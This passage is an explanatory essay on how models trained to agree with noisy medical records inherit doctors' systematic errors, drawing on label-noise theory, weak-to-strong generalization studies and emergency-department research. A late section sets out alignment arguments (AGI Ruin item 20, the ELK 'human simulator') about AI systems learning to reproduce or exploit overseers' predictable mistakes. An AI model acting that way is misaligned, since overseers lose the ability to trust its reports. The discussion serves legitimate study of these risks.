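This step assumes random errors, because it applies the same ρ₊ and ρ₋ to every patient, whatever x is.

The agreement reward favours the answer "disease" when η̃(x) is above one half. If both error rates equal ρ, the formula rearranges to η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½). For any ρ below one half, η̃(x) − ½ and η(x) − ½ have the same sign, so the answer most likely to match the record is also the one most likely to be correct for the patient.

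If the rates differ, setting η̃(x) = ½ and solving for η(x) gives a new threshold:

η(x) = (½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For doctors who miss 30% of cases and wrongly diagnose 2% of the other patients, the threshold is 0.48 / 0.68, or about 71%.

| True probability of disease | Probability that the record lists it | Answer that best matches the record | Answer most likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
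| 10% | 8.8% | no disease | no disease |
| 40% | 29.2% | no disease | no disease |
| 60% | 42.8% | no disease | disease |
| 80% | 56.4% | disease | disease |
| 100% | 70.0% | disease | disease |

The shift harms only patients whose true probability of disease lies between 50% and 71%. The model diagnoses every case that the tests make clear, including the 30% that the doctors missed.

Once doctors miss more than half of all cases of a disease, the threshold for diagnosing it passes 100%. In the Manaus autopsies, doctors had missed 8 of 11 deaths from histoplasmosis and never recorded it in a patient who didn't have it. If those misses were random, the record would list histoplasmosis for only about 27% of patients who certainly had it, so a model trained to agree with the record would never diagnose it.

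A supervised model loses less information because it produces a probability. As long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, η̃ rises with η, so the model still ranks patients correctly. In the example above, anyone who knew the two error rates could recover the right answers by lowering the cut-off from 50% to 36%. Statistical correction methods use this fact. A model that has learned through an agreement reward to give only its answer can't be corrected this way, because it gives no probability to compare with a new cut-off.

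### Noise raises the number of cases needed

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved the classical result for equal error rates. It gives the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers on sight from past inspections, some of which gave the wrong result. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always correct. Each label is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

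A rule that is wrong about a share d of cases disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong. Its disagreement rate is

d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share ρ of the labels. As long as ρ is below one half, every other rule disagrees with more of them, so with enough cases the learner will almost certainly find a rule very close to the correct one.

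The number of cases needed depends on 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With clean labels, a rule that is wrong about 5% of cases disagrees with the labels 5 percentage points more often than the correct rule does. The gap shrinks to 4 points when 10% of labels are wrong and to 1 point when 40% are, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. In Angluin and Laird's proof, the number of cases grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)². For a million candidate rules, an error of at most 5% and 98% confidence, the proof requires about 23,000 cases if 10% of labels are wrong and 368,000 if 40% are. Fewer may be enough, since Laird had already calculated a better bound in 1987. A large hospital database could supply that many cases of a common complaint, but is unlikely to for a rare disease.

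*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) extended the theory to unequal error rates and to cases where the features don't fully determine the true condition. It derived the shifted threshold above and proved that a model trained with an adjustment for the two error rates can approach the best possible accuracy on the true condition as cases accumulate, provided ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1. In the paper's guarantee, noise multiplies the main sampling error by 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 1.47 for rates of 30% and 2%. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so making up for the noise takes about 2.2 times as many cases.

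Both results require error rates that do not vary with the patient's features. Angluin and Laird show why with a small example, adapted here to medicine. Every patient in a group has the disease. Nine in ten have typical symptoms, and doctors miss the disease in 48% of them. The rest have unusual symptoms, and doctors miss it in 60%. The correct rule, that everyone has the disease, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that only patients with typical symptoms have it disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner chooses that rule and is wrong about every patient with unusual symptoms. More records would make the learner more certain to choose it.

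### Chess players and other fallible teachers

Most records come from many doctors, and if they make different mistakes, the commonest answer works like a majority vote. Take five readers who each judge 80% of X-rays correctly and err independently. The probability that at least three of them are right about a given film is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

so the majority is right 94% of the time. In a hospital record each patient often has only one doctor's diagnosis, and the vote then takes place across patients. The model pools people who look alike in their features but saw different doctors.

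The gain depends on the readers' errors being independent. If the five readers always err on the same films, their majority is right 80% of the time, no better than any one of them. If every reader misreads the same 10% of films, and each is independently right eight times in nine on the rest, each reader's accuracy is still 80%. The majority of five is then right 89% of the time, and adding more readers cannot raise that above 90%.

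*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as a model outperforming the best of the experts who produced its training data. The researchers trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of human chess games. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models were given the moves and result of each game, but no ratings and no reward for good moves.

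Whether a model surpassed its players depended on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable answers. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model reproduces the experts' mixture of moves, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat its best expert if every expert contributes equally to each situation, because its average reward is then the average of theirs. Near a temperature of 0, the model almost always plays the move it rates most probable, which amounts to a majority vote. At this setting, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. Rewarding a model for agreement during training also pushes it towards giving the answer it rates most probable.

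Most of the improvement came from a minority of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

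The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than the weaker groups did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, whereas a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added. If that is right, voting removes careless mistakes but leaves those that come from a shared lack of understanding. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of solutions beyond any human expert. They relate their result to *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

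Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call this cancelling of errors *skill denoising* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They tested it with simulated experts writing about invented people and places. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. A language model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues designed the simulation so that the experts' errors were independent, and they warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors "are rarely uncorrelated".

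A model can also become more accurate than the experts it learned from in two ways that do not rely on errors cancelling. In *skill selection*, experts write more about what they know, so correct answers are overrepresented in the data. Something similar happens in medicine when cardiologists make most of the heart diagnoses. In *skill generalization*, the model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

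### How much of radiologists' error is random?

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied how doctors err, using 4,663,840 chest X-ray cases from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, read by 3,199 radiologists. X-rays usually go to whoever is on duty, so after adjustment for time and place, different radiologists see comparable patients. They counted a miss when a patient received no pneumonia diagnosis at first but got one within the next ten days.

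Radiologists can differ in skill, meaning how accurately they read a film, and in preference, meaning how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in preference. Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *Roy Models*, explains that radiologists with noisier readings diagnose more patients to keep their misses down, but still miss more.

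To separate the two, Chan and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each patient has a hidden score and has pneumonia if the score exceeds 1.635. Excluding the roughly one third of patients whose X-rays had nothing to do with pneumonia, 5.1% have a score that high. The radiologist sees a noisy version of the score and diagnoses pneumonia when it exceeds a personal cut-off. The correlation between the noisy version and the actual score averages 0.85, ranging from 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill to 0.93 for one at the 90th. On average, radiologists treat a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

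If all radiologists had the same skill, their diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and their miss rates 78% less. These percentages describe differences between radiologists, not the share of misses that are random.

The estimated errors are more useful for training. For every true case of pneumonia, there are an estimated 0.194 misses and 1.268 false alarms. These figures put ρ₊ at about 19% and ρ₋ at about 7%, and imply that around 60% of recorded pneumonia diagnoses are wrong. The false alarm estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.44 per true case, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

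These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much a model could gain in the best case, where each radiologist's noise is independent of the others' and the film contains all the information about the hidden score. An average radiologist has a cut-off of 1.252 and a correlation of 0.855, and is more likely than not to diagnose pneumonia when the score is above 1.252 / 0.855, or 1.46. A model that always gave the most common recorded answer would therefore flag every patient above 1.46. It would miss nobody with pneumonia and raise about 0.4 false alarms per true case, compared with 1.27 in the recorded diagnoses.

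The remaining false alarms come from caution that the radiologists share. Even a radiologist at the 10th percentile of caution treats a missed diagnosis as 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging their diagnoses cancels random individual errors but does not remove the effect of shared caution. Such caution may be sensible when deciding whether to give antibiotics, but a model that treats the recorded diagnosis as the true condition will learn to diagnose pneumonia in some patients who do not have it.

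Real gains would probably be smaller. Chan and colleagues estimate that if two radiologists pooled independent readings of each film, misses would fall from 0.194 to 0.108 per true case and false alarms from 1.268 to 0.947. They regard this improvement as an upper bound, because radiologists at the same location may share some of their noise. An infection hidden behind the heart, for example, could mislead most of them. The data cannot show how much noise they share, since each case has only one assigned radiologist. More encouragingly, radiologists who read more chest X-rays tend to be more skilled, so the better readers supply more of the labels, as in skill selection.

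The estimates also leave out pneumonia that no radiologist could have seen on the first film. Some patients had the disease at too early a stage to show, and others developed it afterwards. Chan and colleagues do not count either group as missed. By their figures, the two groups make up about seven in ten of the patients who went home undiagnosed and came back with pneumonia within ten days. Those who already had the disease at the first visit have a wrong label in the record, and a majority vote would not correct it because every radiologist would have written the same thing.

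## Systematic errors: how a model learns to repeat the doctors' mistakes

A model that learns the most common recorded diagnosis for each kind of patient corrects individual doctors' errors only where most doctors are right. If most doctors make the same mistake with a certain kind of patient, and the model can distinguish those patients from others, rewarding it for agreement trains it to repeat the mistake for all of them, including those whose own doctors got the diagnosis right.

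### When the wrong answer earns more

For patients with features x and true condition y, the agreement reward favours a wrong diagnosis b when

P(ỹ = b | x) > P(ỹ = y | x)

For a single disease and patients who certainly have it, this becomes ρ₊(x) > ½, meaning that doctors miss the disease in more than half of the patients who look like x.

When doctors choose among many diagnoses, the errors must also pile up on one alternative.

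As in Angluin and Laird's example, more records do not help. Suppose doctors record the correct diagnosis for 40% of patients in a recognisable group and the same wrong one for the other 60%. If the training data contain 11 such patients, the correct diagnosis has a 25% chance of being the more common one. With 101 patients the chance is 2%, and with thousands it is practically zero.

In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 stroke patients. Of these, 900 have typical symptoms, such as a drooping face or weakness on one side, and doctors correctly record a stroke in 95% of them. The other 100 have atypical symptoms, such as dizziness, and doctors record a stroke in 40 of them and a benign condition in 60. The model's inputs are good enough to identify every stroke and to tell typical from atypical symptoms. Training continues until the model earns the highest possible reward.

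| | Strokes | Recorded by the doctors | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 900 | 855 (95%) | 900 (100%) |
| Atypical symptoms | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 900 (90%) |

For the atypical strokes, "benign" matches 60 records and "stroke" matches 40, so the model always answers "benign". It therefore misses every atypical stroke, whereas the doctors diagnosed 40% of them correctly. Anyone who looked only at the total would still call the training a success, because the model finds 90% of all strokes, slightly more than the doctors.

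The model misdiagnoses these patients because its inputs let it distinguish atypical strokes from typical ones. If it could tell strokes from benign conditions but not typical strokes from atypical ones, all 1,000 patients would form a single group in which 89.5% of records list a stroke, and the model would diagnose every one of them correctly. More detailed inputs can therefore make a model less accurate for some patients.

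The outcome also depends on whether the doctors recorded more than half of the atypical strokes. If they had recorded 55 of the 100, the same training would have produced a model that finds them all. With only 40 recorded, a supervised model would still give each atypical stroke a probability of 40%, and a doctor who ordered a scan whenever the probability exceeded 10% would catch all of them.

### Doctors' errors follow patterns

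Doctors miss diagnoses more often in some patients than in others. The diagnosis recorded at a first visit may be wrong more often than right for spinal abscess and for some strokes with mild or vague symptoms, where published miss rates reach about 60%.

Error rates can also differ by race. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, examined 1,368,560 visits to Florida emergency departments in 2016 by adults with a symptom associated with stroke. They used later visits to determine who had had a stroke, because patients sent home with an unrecognised stroke usually come back soon. By this measure, doctors missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in other patients. Adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and insurance did not shrink the gap, and over 90% of it came from doctors ordering brain scans less often for Black patients. False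 diagnoses of stroke were rare in both groups, at about 0.03%.

Return visits are an imperfect check because they miss strokes that no doctor ever recognised and strokes in patients who went to a hospital in another state. If Black patients were less likely to return, the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

An agreement reward would teach the model to require more evidence to diagnose a stroke in Black patients than in others. It would still diagnose strokes in Black patients with unmistakable signs, because both miss rates are below one half. If errors are random within each group, the formula for unequal error rates puts the threshold for diagnosing a stroke at 69% for Black patients and 60% for the others. A patient with a 65% chance of a stroke would then be diagnosed with one if white but not if Black. Leaving race out of the inputs would not reliably prevent this, because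 other features in a record are correlated with race.

The 28% is also an average. If most of the missed strokes were in Black patients who came in with dizziness or a headache, the rate for that group could be above one half. The model would then treat these patients like the atypical patients in the invented example.

### Mistakes that are easy or hard to imitate

Researchers seldom know the true condition behind a hospital record, so it is hard to count the mistakes a model has copied from doctors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided this problem by using a small language model in place of the human expert. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They had the correct answers to all the examples, so they could see which of the small model's mistakes the larger one copied.

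Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

In one experiment with images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 64.2% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained student, or 42%. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

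Burns and colleagues varied the pattern of the mistakes while keeping their number the same, to find out what the student's gain depends on. They used the numerical features that a mid-sized language model computes for SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. The supervisors could use only some of these features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor's mistakes exactly. After training on a supervisor's labels, the student did hardly better than that supervisor.

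Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. When they added random flips to a supervisor's own labels, the student was about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels. Hospital records probably contain a similar mixture of random and systematic errors, so a model trained on them would avoid the doctors' occasional slips but repeat the mistakes they habitually share.

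The pattern of errors also mattered on other language tasks. Students quickly picked up the mistake when the wrong labels all belonged to the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the same number of wrong labels fell at random. Question length, like atypical symptoms in the stroke example, is an easily recognised feature that marks where the labels are wrong.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question. The average share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

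When the supervisor's mistakes were natural, though, students copied fewer of them than they would have if they had fit the labels perfectly. Given unlimited data, a student that matched its labels exactly would recover none of the performance gap. In practice, the data were limited and training was short, and larger students repeated the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones.

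Longer training tended to increase the copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a hospital with only its own records does not have.

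Burns and colleagues had more success by adding a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method can help only where the student's own answer tends to be better than the label.

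How well these results carry over to doctors is uncertain. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate than those of a small language model. This warning seems to apply to medicine, because language models train on huge amounts of text written by doctors.

### When a stronger model resists its supervisor's mistakes

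A student is less likely to adopt a mistake if its earlier training points to the right answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Students improved more on tasks where their initial predictions differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor.

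Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student got 71.9% of these right. Each question had two possible answers, so on the remaining 28% the student repeated the supervisor's mistake.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a mathematical model of how earlier knowledge could survive such training. In the model, a task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part. A pretrained student learns the easy part from the teacher's labels and keeps what it had already learned of the hard part. In the same way, a language model might keep the textbook knowledge that sudden dizziness can mean a stroke while learning from hospital records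 how doctors write their notes. But the analysis covers a single step of training on the network's features, and thousands of steps that reward "benign" for dizzy patients could overwrite that knowledge.

When earlier training doesn't help, wrong labels can do lasting damage. According to *SIMIT* (2026), when wrong labels match a model's own mistakes, continued training reinforces those mistakes. Training on doctors' records would therefore not correct a model that already makes the same mistakes as the doctors.

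Medical images provide the most direct comparison of patterned and random errors. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026), an AI model called BiomedCLIP labelled 50,000 small images of lymph-node tissue as containing cancer or not, with an error rate of 27.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained student models on these labels plus 10 to 1,000 correct ones. The students' AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with cancer than to a random one without, was about 0.84 to 0.85. When the researchers replaced BiomedCLIP's mistakes with randomly flipped labels at the same error rate, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.96.

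Using larger students or more of BiomedCLIP's labels did not solve the problem. Students with 8 million to 89 million parameters all levelled off at an AUC between 0.84 and 0.87. A student trained on 5,000 correct labels alone reached 0.970. Adding 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered this to 0.954, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. Burns and colleagues had found that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but their students were language models with broad earlier training. Nearly all the students in the tissue experiment had trained only on general photographs before, so the larger ones probably knew no more about cancer than the smaller ones.

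The other two image collections complicate the result. On photographs of skin lesions, AUC was 0.08 to 0.20 lower with patterned errors than with random ones. Some of that difference may come from coarse labels, because BiomedCLIP only separated malignant from benign, while the student models had to learn eight diagnoses.

On chest X-rays, patterned errors did less harm than random ones, by 0.03 to 0.04. The students had to learn 15 labels, most of them for uncommon findings. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random produced more false cases of these findings than true ones, whereas BiomedCLIP's rough division into normal and abnormal films kept some useful information. Random errors are therefore not always less harmful when data are limited. The patterned errors all came from an AI model, so the experiments show how such errors can harm a student, but not how far doctors' errors follow patterns.

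The mix of patients also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed a teacher that learns from data with one share of minority cases, then labels data with another share for a student to learn from. With enough labels, the student outperforms the teacher if the two shares are equal. The gain tends to shrink as the shares diverge, and the student can fail to outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels. A similar mismatch could arise if doctors who had trained where atypical strokes were rare worked at a hospital where they were common. But the result concerns average error, so a student could outperform its teacher overall and still do badly on minority cases.

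Another line of theory connects the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality of this form:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a residual. If the student reproduced every label, the misfit would be zero and the inequality would guarantee no improvement. Training with an agreement reward makes the misfit as small as possible. The student then disagrees only with labels it cannot predict, so only the random errors disappear.

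A shortage of labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student model with exactly the same capacity as its teacher can outperform the teacher after training on a limited number of the teacher's labels. But *Trust Functions* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that students of weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct labels.

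These results affect whose records a hospital should use. Suppose one doctor diagnoses 90% of patients correctly but always misses the same recognisable 10%, while another diagnoses 80% correctly and errs at random. A model trained on the first doctor's records would stay at 90%, while one trained on the second's could approach 100%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the general point that the best supervisor depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

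### The alignment argument about human error

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have a broader version of this worry. Developers train many AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters make mistakes too. Item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, describes these mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the most accurate prediction of a rating must include the rater's errors. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what earns high ratings would kill the raters.

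The stroke example supports the part of item 20 about learning but not the part about killing. The doctors' mistakes are predictable from the symptoms, and the model that earns the most reward reproduces them. But a diagnostic model answers questions about whichever patients arrive, and its mistakes harm those patients. The lethal conclusion also requires a system that can seek out or create situations that people misjudge, and that is capable enough to do so on a large scale. The argument is not obvious even to careful readers. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about item 20, opens with one participant admitting that they don't understand it.

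Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describe more precisely what a model might learn from human answers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, bases its answers on what the AI has computed about the vault. Another, the *human simulator*, gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

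According to Christiano and colleagues, training favors the human simulator over the direct translator if the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake. In the stroke example, a direct translator would diagnose all 1,000 strokes and match 895 records. A human simulator that always gave the doctors' most common answer would match 915.

When doctors' mistakes are random, a model that simulates the doctors has no advantage over one that diagnoses correctly, because it cannot predict which patients the mistakes will affect. If models are rewarded for agreeing with the recorded diagnoses, simulating the doctors earns more only where a mistake is more common than the correct diagnosis. Supervised training is more sensitive because it scores probabilities, so it favours simulation wherever the doctors' error rate varies with the patient's features, even if it varies only between 5% and 20%.

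Correct labels would remove the advantage of copying, but the model could still learn either reporter. Christiano and colleagues point out that both fit the training data equally well if people never err, and that it isn't obvious which one training would find.

In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimistic Simplicia debates the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia finds it plausible in theory that systematic errors in human ratings would favour gaming the training process. But she points to experiments in which neural networks learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings should lead to death instead of slightly worse performance. She thinks the answer depends on how deep learning works in practice and can't be found by philosophical argument alone.

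Simplicia adds the condition that the correct label must be slightly more common than the most common wrong one. This holds if the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, because the correct digit then gets three labels on average and each wrong digit gets two. It would fail if most of the labels for a handwritten 7 were "1". It also fails for the atypical strokes, where "benign" labels outnumber "stroke" labels by 60 to 40.

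Her prediction of a small loss fits the average in the stroke example, where detection rises by half a percentage point, but it fails for the 100 atypical patients, who lose every correct diagnosis. For her reply to hold for these patients, either training must stop before the model fits the labels, or the model's earlier knowledge must outweigh the labels. The results for the larger student models of Burns and colleagues give this premise some support, but the tissue images show that it can fail. Yudkowsky's argument requires training to be thorough enough for the model to learn the errors. An agreement reward encourages the model to learn them, because calling an atypical stroke "benign" raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 0.6.

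## Patients who were never tested, and records that reveal what the doctor believed

A record can also be wrong because nobody ran the test that would have found the disease. Diagnosis codes have no entry for "never checked". If a doctor sends a patient with a heart attack home without testing for one, the record contains no heart attack code, so the patient gets the label ỹ = 0, the same as a patient whose test was negative.

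Under *selective testing*, the true condition comes to light only in patients whom a doctor chose to test. If the test itself is accurate, the share of patients with features x whose record lists the disease is

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = P(tested | x) × P(y = 1 | x, tested)

Suppose doctors test half of the patients with certain symptoms, and 80% of those tests are positive. The record then lists the disease for only 40% of these patients, so an agreement reward teaches a model to answer "no disease" for all of them, even though no doctor misread a test. The model will copy this omission in any group it can recognise where doctors test fewer than half of the patients who have the disease. Most of the racial gap in missed strokes that Philip and Ozkaya measured in Florida came from scans that doctors did not order.

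Leaving untested patients out of the training data creates the opposite bias, because doctors choose whom to test based partly on things that are never recorded. In *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, Baicker and Obermeyer give the example of a chest bruise that explains a patient's chest pain. Untested patients therefore tend to be healthier than tested patients with similar records, and a model trained only on tested patients will overestimate the risk of untested ones.

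### Heart attack tests at one hospital

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (first circulated in 2019, published in a journal in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for missed heart attacks among untested patients without assuming that either the doctors or their own model was right. The study covers 246,265 emergency department visits at a large, top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015, excluding patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis.

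They use "heart attack" to mean a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist guides an instrument into these arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. Doctors sometimes first order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can itself cause a stroke or kidney failure, so doctors can't give it to everyone. At this hospital, 2.9% of visits led to one of the two tests within ten days.

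Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on the tested patients to predict whose test would be positive. They counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests. The model's inputs were 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, such as age, earlier diagnoses, past laboratory results and the main symptom noted at triage. To draw on the much larger group of untested patients, they also gave the model a prediction of later heart trouble in that group.

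The model ranked tested patients well by risk. Among those not used to train it, fewer than 2% of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, compared with more than half in the highest-risk tenth. Doctors had therefore tested many people who were predictably unlikely to benefit. In the lowest-risk fifth, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life it saved. About 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common limit for good value.

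Under-testing is harder to establish. In the highest-risk group, doctors had tested only 38% of patients, and 43% of those tests were positive. Counting every untested patient as healthy would put the group's risk at about 16% (0.38 × 0.43). But applying the model's predictions to high-risk untested patients in the held-out sample gives a figure that is far too high. It implies 2,738 further positive tests, ten times the 266 that doctors had found. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiograms, which the doctors had seen but the main model did not use, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one.

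They therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. An untreated blockage tends to cause trouble soon, so they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late-diagnosed heart attacks in the 30 days after the visit. Under clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had one. In the highest of ten risk groups, 15.6% did. That group made up only 0.15% of the untested, but the next group was five times as large and its rate was 6.8%, also above the threshold. These rates may be too low because, except for deaths, they include only events in patients who returned to the same hospital system.

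In the highest-risk quarter, 41% of patients had neither a definitive test nor a troponin test, a cheap blood test for damaged heart muscle. Doctors who had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment would still have ordered a troponin test, because it guides other care. Of these unsuspected patients, 6.6% had an adverse event within 30 days.

A natural experiment provides more direct evidence. Triage nurses pass their impressions to the doctors, and testing rates differ between shifts. Which shift a patient gets is largely random after accounting for the hour, weekday and time of year. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

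On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts. The difference is 2.5 percentage points (32%) in the paper's introduction and 2.6 points (34%) in its detailed results. The experiment can't show whether testing would help patients whom doctors leave untested even on the highest-testing shifts.

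When doctors tested less, they tested fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones. Between the highest-testing and lowest-testing quarters of shifts, the testing rate fell from 3.0% to 0.4% for the lowest-risk patients and from 32.3% to 5.8% for the highest-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors both over-test and under-test. They would drop 62% of current tests and add new ones equal to at least 16% of the current number. Under less cautious assumptions, the additions would nearly equal the current number. Medicare claims from across the country showed both problems too.

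The gaps in testing also follow a pattern that a model could learn. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. The statistical model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors gave too much weight to striking symptoms and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. The missing heart attack labels are therefore likely to be systematic errors, concentrated in patients without chest pain.

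### When the label measures contact with doctors

Before a stroke appears in a record, the patient has to go to hospital and see a doctor who suspects it, orders a scan and writes down the result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that a model trained on the diagnoses in such records learns to predict both the disease and these steps.

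Their example was a model that used emergency patients' records to predict a stroke soon after the visit. As expected, an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease were among the strongest predictors, but so were accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and sinusitis. Colon cancer screening is unlikely to cause a stroke, but someone who has been screened probably tends to go to the doctor, and doctors are more likely to diagnose a stroke in patients they see.

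Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 20 people in each group have a stroke. In the first group, people see doctors readily, so 18 of the 20 go to hospital and doctors diagnose 16. In the second, only 10 go and doctors diagnose 8. A model trained on these records would put the risk at 1.6% in the first group and 0.8% in the second, although the true risk is 2% in both. If a hospital then offered preventive care to the patients with the highest predicted risk, it would favour people who already get the most care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models can magnify human errors as well as reproduce them.

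Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, provide a general framework for such *proxy labels*, recorded quantities that stand in for what people really want to know. They draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has five main elements:

- **Y\***, the outcome of interest, which corresponds to the true condition y;
- **Y**, the proxy in the data, which corresponds to the recorded label ỹ;
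- **X**, the information available to the model;
- **Z**, information that only the human has, such as the bruise on the chest;
- **D**, the decision, for instance to test or to treat.

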